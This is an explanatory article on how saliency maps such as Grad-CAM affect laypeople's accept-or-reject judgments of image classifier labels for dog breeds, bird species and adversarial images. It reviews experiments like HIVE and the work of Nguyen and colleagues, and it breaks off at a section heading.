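# Saliency maps and wrong AI labels: how laypeople classify birds, dogs and adversarial images

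## Saliency maps, hard categories and the accept-or-reject test

A saliency map is a picture that marks the areas of an image that most influenced a classifier's label. A classifier here is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes in a photograph and outputs the name of a category, such as "teapot", "lorikeet" or "malamute". Researchers also call the maps heatmaps or attribution maps, and usually lay them over the photograph in colour, with red for the most influential areas. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found 68 studies of how such maps affect people's performance, most of them published after 2020.

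Saliency maps seem most needed in categories that people do not know well. Someone who cannot tell an Eskimo dog from a malamute has little basis for judging a program's label of "malamute". A map showing what drove the label might help, but it might also make a wrong label more convincing or make no difference. Researchers have defended all three positions, mostly with experiments from 2017 to 2024 that used the classifiers of those years.

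### A photograph, a label and a confidence score

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, introduced participants to a robot named Sam with the line "I'm 30% confident this is a labrador retriever." Participants could agree or disagree. Adding a heatmap to the photograph, with a red patch across the dog's body, gives the example all the essential elements of these experiments.

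Sam ran on ResNet-34, a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The photograph enters the network as a grid of pixel colours. Each layer runs a set of small filters over the output of the layer before it, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and late ones to parts such as ears. The last of these layers produces 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells each. To get a raw score for "Labrador retriever", the network averages each map down to one number, multiplies each average by a weight learned for that breed, and adds up the products. It calculates raw scores for the other 999 categories in the same way, with different weights.

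A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p^c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the raw score for category $c$. The category with the highest probability becomes the label, and its probability is the confidence score. That score can be as low as 30% if, for example, golden retriever gets 25% and the rest is divided into small shares among other breeds. A label with a high score can still be wrong. ResNet-34 labels about 73% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, and Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 dog photographs that it had mislabelled with a score of 80% or more.

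### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed Grad-CAM, the method most of the experiments use. Müller counted it in 57% of the studies. The method works backwards from the raw score of one label.

Take the Labrador. For every cell of every feature map in the last layer, the method computes a gradient: how much the Labrador score would rise if the number in that cell rose a little. It then averages these gradients over all the cells of a feature map. The average is the weight of that map (also called a channel), written $\alpha_k^c$ for channel $k$ and label $c$:

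$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

$A_{ij}^k$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells, 49 in ResNet-34. Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero (the operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

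Suppose there are only two channels. One responds to floppy ears and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell on the dog's head, the ear channel reads 4 and the grass channel reads 1, so the total is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. In a cell on the lawn, the ear channel reads 0 and the grass channel reads 5, so the total is −1.0 and the map shows zero. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because those cells probably belong to another category in the picture. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes spread beyond the labelled object.

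The last step enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to fit a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel a blend of the nearest cells' values, so participants see a smooth map instead of coarse squares.

For a picture of a dog on a lawn this is good enough, since the cloud sits on the dog. It is much less useful when the label depends on a detail. If two breeds differ only in a tan spot above the eye, about 10 pixels wide, the spot fills a tenth of one cell, and the interpolation blends that cell with its neighbours. Red over the dog's head could then come from the spot, the ear, the muzzle or all of them, and a person cannot tell from the map whether the spot mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this problem when their map located a cat but left it unclear why the label was "tiger cat". They multiplied Grad-CAM by a finer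 pixel-level method to bring out the stripes. Nguyen and colleagues showed their participants plain Grad-CAM.

More pixels would not solve every problem with Grad-CAM. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that the method falls short because it marks whatever raises the label's score, including features that raise the scores of look-alike categories just as much. Their example is the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. Grad-CAM marks the body, and its maps for the two species on the same photograph are nearly identical. This happens because, in a network built like ResNet-34, the channel weights $\alpha_k^c$ are, up to a constant, the weights the network learned for the category, and similar species end up with similar weights. A layperson who compared the maps for the right and wrong labels would therefore see almost no difference.

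Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a share of the rival's channel weights, $\alpha_k^c - \gamma\alpha_k^d$, with $\gamma$ normally at 0.6, so that shared features fade and the wings stand out. They masked the 5% of pixels that a map marked most strongly and measured how much more the network's confidence fell for the true species than for its closest look-alike. On bird photographs the difference was 0.112 with their method and 0.101 with plain Grad-CAM. The gain is modest, and the test did not measure whether people would judge labels any better.

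Grad-CAM has a different weakness in some other networks. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that averaging the gradients can highlight places the network did not use and tends to make the marked area bigger and smoother. Averaging does not cause these problems in ResNet-34's last layer, because the network averages each feature map before weighting it, so the gradient is the same in all 49 cells.

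### Extremal Perturbation and the classifier-blind map

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, start from how little of a photograph the network needs. Their method, Extremal Perturbation, blurs everything except a region of fixed size, and reshapes that region until the score for the label is as high as it can get:

$$m_a = \underset{m:\ \mathrm{area}(m)=a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

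In this formula $x$ is the photograph, $m$ a mask with area $a$, $m \otimes x$ the photograph with everything outside the mask blurred, and $\Phi$ the raw score. The search runs for several areas. The extremal mask is the smallest one whose score still reaches a chosen level, which Fong and colleagues set at the score of the untouched photograph. They allow only smooth masks, since an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that manipulate the network and reveal little about its normal behaviour. For the Labrador the result might be a tight blob over the muzzle and one ear. Nguyen and colleagues added up four masks, covering 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% of the pixels, and smoothed them with a kernel about 20 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, so this map is also too coarse to pick out a detail as small as a spot above the eye.

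The classifier-blind map is a decoy that looks like a saliency map, but a separate program makes it without using the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues used PoolNet, a network trained to highlight the most prominent object in a picture. PoolNet would produce the same map for the Labrador photograph, with heat over the whole dog, whether the label was "Labrador retriever", "beagle" or "teapot". In one of their examples, a water bird labelled "American coot", Grad-CAM marked a wide area, Extremal Perturbation a narrow one, and PoolNet the entire bird. If people judge labels as well with the decoy as with a real map, then any help the maps gave did not come from information about the classifier.

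Müller stresses that even a perfect saliency map shows only which part of an image influenced the network, not which feature of that part. Heat on the Labrador's ear could mean that the network responded to the ear's shape, colour, length or fur texture.

### Breeds and species

That limit matters most in fine-grained classification, which means telling apart closely similar categories. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts it with generic recognition, where the program only has to decide whether a picture contains a bird, a fruit or a dog. Fine-grained categories differ in small ways, and members of the same category vary a lot in pose, size and angle. Both facts make the task hard for laypeople, who are defined here as participants with no expertise in the categories or in machine learning.

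Most of the material comes from two collections of photographs. *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization* (Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stanford Dogs, which contains 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds, all from ImageNet. Basset hounds and bloodhounds have very similar faces but differ in colour, while Japanese spaniels and papillons are very similar in colour but have different faces, so no single part of the dog is enough to tell every pair of breeds apart. Beagles can also look different from one another simply because of their age. A network trained on ImageNet, such as ResNet-34, already has an output for each of the 120 breeds, so it needs no further training.

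The bird collection is CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species and had online workers mark 15 body parts and 312 attributes, such as belly colour. Researchers can use those marks to check whether a heatmap falls on a part that matters. Wah and colleagues report that some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers. Caltech, which hosts the collection, warns that CUB's test pictures may overlap with ImageNet's training pictures, so a network trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test pictures.

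A natural error is a wrong label that the classifier gives an unaltered photograph. An adversarial image is a photograph that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The change is usually so faint that a person still sees an ordinary picture of the same subject.

### The accept-or-reject task

In an accept-or-reject task, a person looks at an image and the AI's label and decides whether the label is right. Nguyen and colleagues ran it online with 320 laypeople. Before each question, participants read a short definition of the category in the label and looked at three training photographs of it. They then saw the image, the label, the confidence score and, depending on the group, a map. Everyone answered five practice questions with feedback, then 40 without. Ten of the 40 were easy questions meant to screen out people who clicked at random.

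Four things can happen:

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The label is right** | correct acceptance | wrong rejection |
| **The label is wrong** | wrong acceptance | correct rejection |

If Sam labels a golden retriever a Labrador, a "yes" is a wrong acceptance. A "no" counts as correct even if the participant thinks the dog is a poodle, because participants are never asked for the true breed. Team accuracy is the share of all decisions, both acceptances and rejections, that are correct.

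That share depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Write $p$ for the proportion of right labels in the test, $a$ for the share of right labels that people accept and $r$ for the share of wrong labels that they reject. Then

$$\text{team accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

In a hypothetical example with two groups, people without a map accept 80% of right labels and reject 50% of wrong ones. People with a map are more trusting, accepting 90% of right labels and rejecting only 30% of wrong ones.

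| | No map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on 80 of 100 images | 74% | 78% |
| AI right on 50 of 100 images | 65% | 60% |
| AI right on none | 50% | 30% |

People behave the same way in every row, but the map appears to help in the first row and hurt in the others. It would neither help nor hurt if the AI were right two times in three. A single accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing the mix of images used.

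This problem arises in the real experiments. Nguyen and colleagues chose their unaltered dog photographs so that half the labels were right, and a person who accepted every label would have scored 50%. In the collection they drew from, ResNet-34 was right about 77% of the time, so the same person would have scored about 77%. They therefore sorted the photographs into six bins, by confidence score and by whether the label was right, and weighted the accuracy in each bin by how common such images are in the full collection. Correctly labelled photographs with a high confidence score make up 71% of the dogs, so the weighted accuracy mostly reflects how people treat easy, correct labels. Adversarial images have no natural mix to weight by. Their labels are all wrong, so accuracy is the share of labels that people reject.

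### What to compare the map with

A study that shows one group saliency maps needs a control group that sees the image, the label and the confidence score, but no map. Many people would reject a "Labrador" label at 30% confidence because of the score alone. If the control group saw no AI output, the benefit of the score would be wrongly attributed to the map. Müller had to leave out a set of studies on finding targets in images because they did not separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no earlier computer vision study with a group that saw only the score. They also showed each participant only one kind of explanation, whether heatmaps or nearest neighbours, which are the training photographs of the predicted category that are closest to the input in the network's feature space.

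Some studies compare maps with random guessing. This is a weak test, because people who ignored the map and relied on the score could also beat random guessing.

The last comparison is with an AI-only baseline, in which a fixed rule accepts every label whose confidence score reaches a threshold and rejects the rest. Nguyen and colleagues tried thresholds from 5 to 95% on the dog photographs. At 5%, the rule accepted nearly everything and was right 77.4% of the time. It did best at 50%, with 81.1% accuracy. At 95%, it rejected so many correct labels that accuracy fell to 55.9%. They tuned the threshold on the same photographs they scored it on, which slightly overstates the rule's accuracy. The 50% threshold would reject Sam's Labrador, which scored 30%. People may judge labels better with a map than without one and still do worse than the threshold rule.

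## The view that saliency maps lead people to accept wrong labels

A saliency map can make a wrong label look well founded. Suppose a classifier labels a Bernese mountain dog "Gordon setter", and Grad-CAM highlights the dog's head and chest in red. A layperson who knows neither breed correctly learns that the label came from the dog and not the grass, but could easily mistake this for a reason to accept the label. On this view, the maps do harm even when they work as intended, because the highlighted area looks sensible whether the label is right or wrong.

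Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) state the view most directly in *HIVE*, concluding that explanations "engender human trust, even for incorrect predictions". They also measured how often the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map falls on the bird in CUB photographs, using a 50-layer network that labelled 81% of the test pictures correctly. According to the supplementary material, the hottest point of the map for the predicted species was on the bird in 92% of correctly labelled photographs and 83% of mislabelled ones. For the mislabelled photographs, the figure for the true species' map was lower, at 73%. Someone who accepts a label because the hottest point is on the bird would therefore accept most of the wrong labels.

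The case that people actually judge labels this way rests mainly on two experiments. Nguyen and colleagues compared the accuracy of people who saw maps with that of people who did not. Kim and colleagues measured how many wrong labels people believed when the labels came with an explanation.

### A comparison with and without maps

Nguyen and colleagues ran their accept-or-reject task with two sets of photographs, one showing only dogs and one drawn from the whole of ImageNet. About half of ImageNet's categories are man-made objects, so laypeople know many of them from daily life.

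The participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a paid-study website. Their results were kept only if they answered at least eight of ten screening questions correctly in the dog experiment, or all ten in the ImageNet experiment. That left 159 people in the dog experiment and 161 in the ImageNet one, in groups of 30 to 35. Every group saw the label and the confidence score. One group saw only these, while the other four each also saw a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, a classifier-blind map or three nearest neighbours. Each person's accuracy was calculated from 30 answers, excluding the screening questions.

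Each experiment used 450 photographs. ResNet-34 had labelled 150 of them correctly and 150 wrongly, and the remaining 150 were adversarial images. Nguyen and colleagues had first removed 71 dogs that the network had labelled as something other than a dog, because those labels would have been too easy to reject. The 300 unaltered photographs fell into the bins below, with 50 for each entry in the table:

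| Bin | Score when the label is right | Score when the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% or more | under 30% |
| Medium | 40 to 60% | 40 to 60% |
| Hard | under 30% | 80% or more |

"Hard" therefore has little to do with how clear the photograph is. A sharp, well-lit picture of a dog counts as hard if the network gave it the wrong breed with a score of 95%. The score leads people towards the correct answer in the easy bin, barely helps them in the medium bin, and leads them away from the correct answer in the hard bin.

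### Lower accuracy on dogs, but not with every map

These are the average accuracies over all the images, unaltered and adversarial together:

| Shown with the label and score | Dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61.71% | 72.44% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.56% | 72.58% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 56.67% | 73.85% |
| Classifier-blind map | 61.67% | 72.06% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.20% | 76.08% |

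On ImageNet, no map visibly lowered people's scores. On dogs, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps scored five points lower than people who saw only the confidence score, and nearest neighbours lowered scores by about as much. This is roughly what the view predicts, because people can reject a wrong label for an everyday object whatever the map looks like, but they know much less about dog breeds.

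Nguyen and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the people in two groups together by how well they did and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would plausibly explain. On dogs, the groups with Extremal Perturbation and with nearest neighbours did significantly worse than both the group with only the score and the group with the classifier-blind map (p < 0.024). No other pair of groups differed significantly. The test therefore did not show that Grad-CAM did harm, or that Extremal Perturbation was worse than Grad-CAM.

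Nguyen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this, that visual explanations, including saliency maps, hurt people's accuracy on dogs. They tested two real saliency maps and found a significant drop with one. With the other, Grad-CAM, which most studies use, accuracy was 1.15 points lower. The groups compared had 30 and 35 people, and individual scores typically varied by about ten points. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about six points worse to about four points better, which is too wide to rule out real harm or a modest benefit.

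Even the result for Extremal Perturbation is less certain than it looks. An ordinary t-test, which compares averages instead of ranks, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for Extremal Perturbation and about 0.10 for nearest neighbours, calculated from the same published figures. Five groups also allow ten pairwise comparisons, so one false positive at the usual 0.05 threshold would not be surprising. The five-point drop is probably worth taking seriously, but it needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

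People shown the classifier-blind map scored 61.67%, almost exactly the same as people shown no map. This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the view. If any heat on a dog made people more trusting, this map should have lowered their accuracy too. The small region in an Extremal Perturbation map may look more like a reason for naming a specific breed than heat over the whole dog does. That would explain the difference, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

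### Two wrong labels for every right one

The mix of images also affects these scores. Two thirds of the labels in each experiment were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored 67% on average. All five dog groups scored lower than that.

In such a mix, a general willingness to say yes is expensive. If a map makes people accept an extra fraction $d$ of right and wrong labels alike, then in the formula for team accuracy, $p\,a + (1-p)\,r$, the acceptance share $a$ rises by $d$, the rejection share $r$ falls by $d$, and the total changes by

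$$d\,(2p-1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}d \quad \text{when } p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If one label in three were right, a 15-percentage-point increase in acceptance would lower accuracy by five points, even if people were no worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. If three in four were right, the same increase would raise accuracy by 7.5 points. The headline scores for dogs therefore reflect a situation in which the AI is usually wrong. The view is mainly about that situation, but ResNet-34 was right on more than three quarters of the dog photographs in the full collection.

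### The comparison with AI alone

In the study's best-known sentence, from the abstract, Nguyen and colleagues write that on dogs, showing people saliency maps "hurts the performance of human-AI teams compared to AI alone". That sentence is about the team's accuracy, not about whether the maps lead people to accept wrong labels. The comparison is with the AI-only baseline at its best threshold, 50%, on unaltered photographs only. The threshold rule scored 81.14%, and people's weighted accuracy was 76.45%.

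People who saw no map also scored below the rule. The 76.45% appears to be their score, because weighting the confidence-only group's accuracy in each bin gives almost exactly that number. The same calculation for the Grad-CAM group gives about 80%, roughly three points more, mainly because people with the map accepted more of the easy, correct labels. Each group gave only about 100 answers per bin, so the gap could easily be luck, but it runs in the opposite direction from what the abstract suggests. Putting a layperson in charge of the decision lowered accuracy compared with AI alone, but the figures do not show that the map lowered it further.

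The published comparison also favours the laypeople, because it scores them and the threshold rule on different sets of photographs. The rule was scored on all the available dog photographs, about 5,800, whereas people's scores come only from the bins, which leave out labels with confidence scores of 30 to 40% and 60 to 80%. Inside the bins, the rule gets every easy photograph right and every hard one wrong, by definition. Easy photographs make up 74.1% of the dogs in the bins and medium ones 20.2%. If the rule were right on only half of the medium photographs, it would still score about 84%. That is higher than every group's score, including the nearest-neighbour group's 82.88%, which appears to beat AI alone in the published figures.

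The result is different for everyday categories. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, Nguyen and colleagues report 80.79% for the rule, 84.79% for people with only the score and up to 88.77% for people with heatmaps. The same correction would raise the rule to about 84%, close to the result for people with only the score but still well below the best heatmap group. The study therefore gives no sign that heatmaps mislead people when the categories are familiar.

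### HIVE and the labels people believed

The second experiment looks much more alarming. For HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in total, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

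Kim and colleagues tested explanations from Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on CUB birds, and from the first two on ImageNet as well. BagNet is a network that scores small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the sums that decide the label. ProtoPNet stores small patches from training images as prototypes, ten for each bird species. It compares regions of the photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each branch it checks whether a prototype occurs in the photograph, and the answers lead to a species.

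Kim and colleagues hid the name of the predicted category from participants so that they could not answer from their own knowledge of, say, teapots. This makes the task quite different from an ordinary accept-or-reject task, where participants can see the label.

In the agreement task, each person judged the network's predictions for ten photographs, five of which it had classified correctly. They saw each photograph with one explanation and rated the prediction from 1 ("confident prediction is incorrect") to 4 ("confident prediction is correct"). The table shows the share of predictions that people believed.

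| Explanation | Images | Right ones believed | Wrong ones believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

People believed about 60% of the wrong predictions overall. The rate was highest for Grad-CAM on birds, where they believed two-thirds of the wrong predictions and only a slightly larger share of the correct ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who are given an explanation tend to assume the prediction is correct.

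Kim and colleagues compare each result with 50% using a one-sample t-test. Repeating that test on the published averages and spreads shows that people believed significantly more than half of the wrong predictions in three of the six rows (Grad-CAM on birds, ProtoTree on birds and BagNet on ImageNet). In the other three rows, the rates are hard to distinguish from chance, so people may have been guessing when the network was wrong.

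People believed 57.6% of BagNet's wrong predictions on birds and 64.4% on ImageNet, even though its heatmap is part of the calculation and shows almost exactly what the network used. This is evidence against a common reply to bad results with saliency maps, which is that the maps are inaccurate and people would do better with accurate ones.

The dog experiment differed in that Nguyen and colleagues gave everyone three training photographs of the category in the label. The supplementary material for *HIVE* describes a version of the agreement task with similar help. For Grad-CAM on birds, three example photographs helped mostly with right predictions, raising belief in them from 72.4 to 83.2%, while belief in wrong ones fell only from 67.2 to 63.2%.

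### Choosing between four explanations

A weakness of the agreement task is that some people may just say yes a lot. Kim and colleagues therefore treat a second task, the distinction task, as their main test. A person sees the same photograph four times, each time with an explanation for a different category, and picks the explanation for the correct category. People can't say yes to everything in this task, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

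Only the tests of the two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, included photographs that the network had mislabelled. Each person saw ten photographs, five labelled correctly and five incorrectly, with four maps for each. When the label was correct, the maps were for the network's four highest-scoring categories, and when it was wrong, they were for its top three categories and the true one. ProtoPNet's explanations took so long to study that people saw only four photographs, all correctly labelled. With ProtoTree they saw ten, also all correctly labelled, and had to make the last two decisions in the tree themselves.

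| Explanation | Images | Correct choice, network right | Correct choice, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | birds | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | birds | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | birds | 33.8% | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% |

The 71.2% for Grad-CAM on birds probably reflects people's ability to identify the network's prediction rather than the true species. Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four maps belonged to the network's own prediction. When the network was wrong, people identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, but found the true species only 26.4% of the time. The maps helped people work out what the network had predicted but gave them almost no help in judging whether the prediction was correct. When the network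 is right, both questions have the same answer, so people score well on both.

People probably used the strength of the colours as a clue. The supplementary material for *HIVE* explains that the four heatmaps shared one colour scale, so a map with higher values had stronger colours. A person who always chose the most convincing map would tend to follow the network, whether it was right or wrong. This is close to what the view claims people do, and they did it even though the screen showed three alternatives.

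People valued explanations even though the explanations had done little to help them spot errors. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead of one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds for study, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use, such as self-driving cars.

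### The missing control group

Every participant in HIVE saw an explanation. Kim and colleagues explain that a group without one would have had no relevant information to judge by, because the category names were hidden, so they compare their results with chance. This is a sensible reason, but it leaves the central claim without direct support. The agreement task shows that people believe many wrong predictions when they see an explanation, but not that the explanation makes them believe more wrong predictions than they otherwise would.

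The dog experiment is a reason for caution about this view, because people who saw no map still accepted 58% of the natural errors, close to the 60% in HIVE. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but laypeople evidently accept wrong labels for unfamiliar animals at a high rate with or without a heatmap.

*EPIC* (2025) introduced a method that uses prototypes to explain the labels of existing networks, and tested it on ImageNet and CUB. People rejected 44.7% of the wrong labels on ImageNet but only 29.4% on birds, so they accepted about seven in ten wrong bird labels. *EPIC* describes this as consistent with earlier findings for other explanations. It also has the same design gap as HIVE, because its significance tests use random guessing as the comparison.

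### Objections to the design of HIVE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, consider HIVE flawed as a test of part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. In the abstract of the journal version, they say that earlier work had major problems with experiment design and task presentation, which limit its reliability and validity.

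One criticism of HIVE is that it relies on fine-grained ratings. People may not agree on what separates "somewhat confident" from "confident", so their ratings are hard to compare. This is a fair criticism of the similarity ratings that Kim and colleagues collected for prototypes. It matters much less for the rates of belief, which depend only on whether a person chose the "correct" or the "incorrect" side of the scale. It does not affect the distinction task, where people picked one of four options.

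The more serious complaint is that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores, which ProtoPNet weights and adds up to reach a label, and showed prototypes sorted by category. Davoodi and colleagues call this the opposite of how many of these networks operate. The supplementary material for *HIVE* confirms that the study removed the similarity scores, the weights and the total evidence for the species, and showed the prototypes in random order. The aim was to keep a complicated display manageable and to find out which patches people themselves considered similar. However, a low score for the best match might have warned people that the label was wrong. People believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, and might have believed fewer with the full explanation.

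Davoodi and colleagues also object to the rectangles that mark each prototype, since a rectangle can include parts of the bird when the network responded to the background. They add that HIVE covered only two prototype methods on one dataset, and that it used species labels to evaluate prototypes without evidence that the participants knew 200 kinds of bird. That last objection matters less for studying how laypeople cope with wrong labels than for rating the prototypes, because laypeople have difficulty with wrong labels precisely because they don't know the birds.

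These objections do not apply to Grad-CAM or BagNet, which have no prototypes, rectangles or hidden similarity scores, and whose heatmaps were shown. Davoodi and colleagues also describe the HIVE tasks as adequate for ProtoTree, because they follow the network's tree structure. The objection about hidden values therefore mainly weakens one row of the agreement table and does not affect the 67.2% for Grad-CAM on birds.

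In their own experiment, Davoodi and colleagues restored most of the information that HIVE had removed. People saw the ten most active prototypes in ranked order, each with a relative confidence and a category number, and guessed which category the network had picked. With ProtoPNet they were right 96% of the time, compared with 54.5% in HIVE's distinction task. But the question was easier, because the display included the numbers that largely determine the answer and the experiment kept only photographs for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. The experiment also asked what the network had decided, not whether the decision was right, so a high score doesn't show that people would reject wrong labels.

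## The view that saliency maps leave hard classification unchanged

A saliency map might also make no difference. It shows which part of a photograph influenced the classifier's label, but not what about that part mattered. Someone who cannot tell a Siberian husky from a malamute has already looked at the dog's face, so highlighting the face in red doesn't tell them how the two breeds' faces differ.

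Müller credits this argument to Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing the experiments. Müller writes that "saliency maps alone are of little use" where people cannot work out the "what" from the "where".

If this view is right, people should do about as well with a false map as with a real one, and a map that fits the object more closely should not help them more. Researchers have tested both predictions.

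### Why two breeds get nearly the same map

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. On dogs, the maps tended to cover a broad part of the body rather than a specific feature.

The arithmetic of Grad-CAM helps to explain this. If $w_k^c$ is the weight that ResNet-34 has learned for channel $k$ and category $c$, and $b^c$ is a constant, the raw score is:

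$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out what this means for the map. Changing the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^c = Z\,(y^c - b^c), \qquad M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

Up to a constant factor, $M^c$ is the Grad-CAM map before the method sets negative cells to zero. The cells of this full map therefore add up to the raw score, apart from the constants. The map only spreads the score over the photograph, so it can't serve as an independent check on the score.

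Suppose the raw scores are 12 for "husky" and 11.5 for "malamute", and both constants are zero. With 49 cells, the husky map adds up to 588 and the malamute map to 563.5, a difference of about 4%. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the half-point lead gives the husky about 62% and the malamute 38% if the other breeds' probabilities are negligible. A person sees only the husky map, even though nearly all of its heat is matched by an equal amount in the malamute map.

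Two saliency maps with similar totals could have different shapes, but maps for look-alike categories, such as the blue grosbeak and the grandala, usually have similar shapes. The map for the label "husky" looks much the same whether the dog is a husky or a malamute.

### Why a husky, and why not a malamute

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, trace the problem to the question a map is built to answer. A pointwise explanation addresses one category ("Why husky?"), while a contrastive explanation addresses a choice between two ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). They class Grad-CAM as pointwise. They also separate questions about a single category from questions about a group, such as "Why dog?", because fur texture might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu without helping to explain why the picture shows a dog and not a cat.

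People deciding whether to accept the label "husky" usually know they are looking at a dog. They need to know why the network chose "husky" over similar breeds, which a pointwise map was not designed to show.

According to Elisha and colleagues, the usual tests of saliency maps miss this problem because they track the score of only one category. Their own test compares two. For a photograph labelled "husky", they take a map of the areas that favour "shih-tzu" over "husky" and black out the most strongly marked 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they subtract the network's probability for "shih-tzu" from its probability for "husky", and they summarise these differences as the area under the curve. If the map marks the right areas, the difference should stay large. The test measures how the network responds, so a good result would not show that people judge labels any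 better.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took the contrast further by using a second photograph. Their method marks one region in each picture. If the marked part of the first bird looked like the marked part of the second, the classifier would be more likely to choose the second bird's species, for example the red-faced cormorant. This comes much closer to showing the "what", because a person can see how the two regions differ.

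Contrastive heatmaps on a single photograph, such as Finer-CAM's, give laypeople only part of what they need. Once the heatmap has narrowed to a bird's wings, anyone can see what colour the wings are, but the map does not show what colour they should be for a given species.

### Counting the effects in 68 studies

Müller's review (preprint 2024, journal article 2025) is the broadest evidence for this view. It covers 68 studies from 52 publications, found in a search that ended in February 2024. In 47 of the studies, researchers compared saliency maps with a no-explanation condition.

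| Effect of the maps on performance | Share of the 47 studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 55.3% | 26 |
| Some null effect | 70.2% | 33 |
| Some cost | 29.8% | 14 |

The shares add up to 155% because a study can appear in more than one row. A study of doctors grading eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy appears in all three. The maps improved the doctors' accuracy when the disease was present and reduced it when the disease was absent. The dog experiment by Nguyen and colleagues counts as both a null effect and a cost. In the review's appendix, which lists results by study, only about a dozen studies have null effects alone, and about nine have benefits alone.

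Müller warns against reading much into these percentages. They show only that an effect occurred somewhere in a study, not how large or consistent it was. A study with a clear overall benefit and a negative effect in one condition is counted once in each row.

The null effects need particular care because Müller set no minimum for sample size or statistical quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. A null effect can therefore come from a large, careful study that found almost no difference or, as with Grad-CAM on dogs, from a study too small to detect a moderate one.

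The appendix also credits HIVE with several benefits, although HIVE had no group without an explanation. The 55.3% therefore probably includes some results that are weak evidence on whether a map is better than no map. The counts show that failing to find an effect is common, but they can't show that the typical effect is zero.

### Tasks about the image and tasks about the AI

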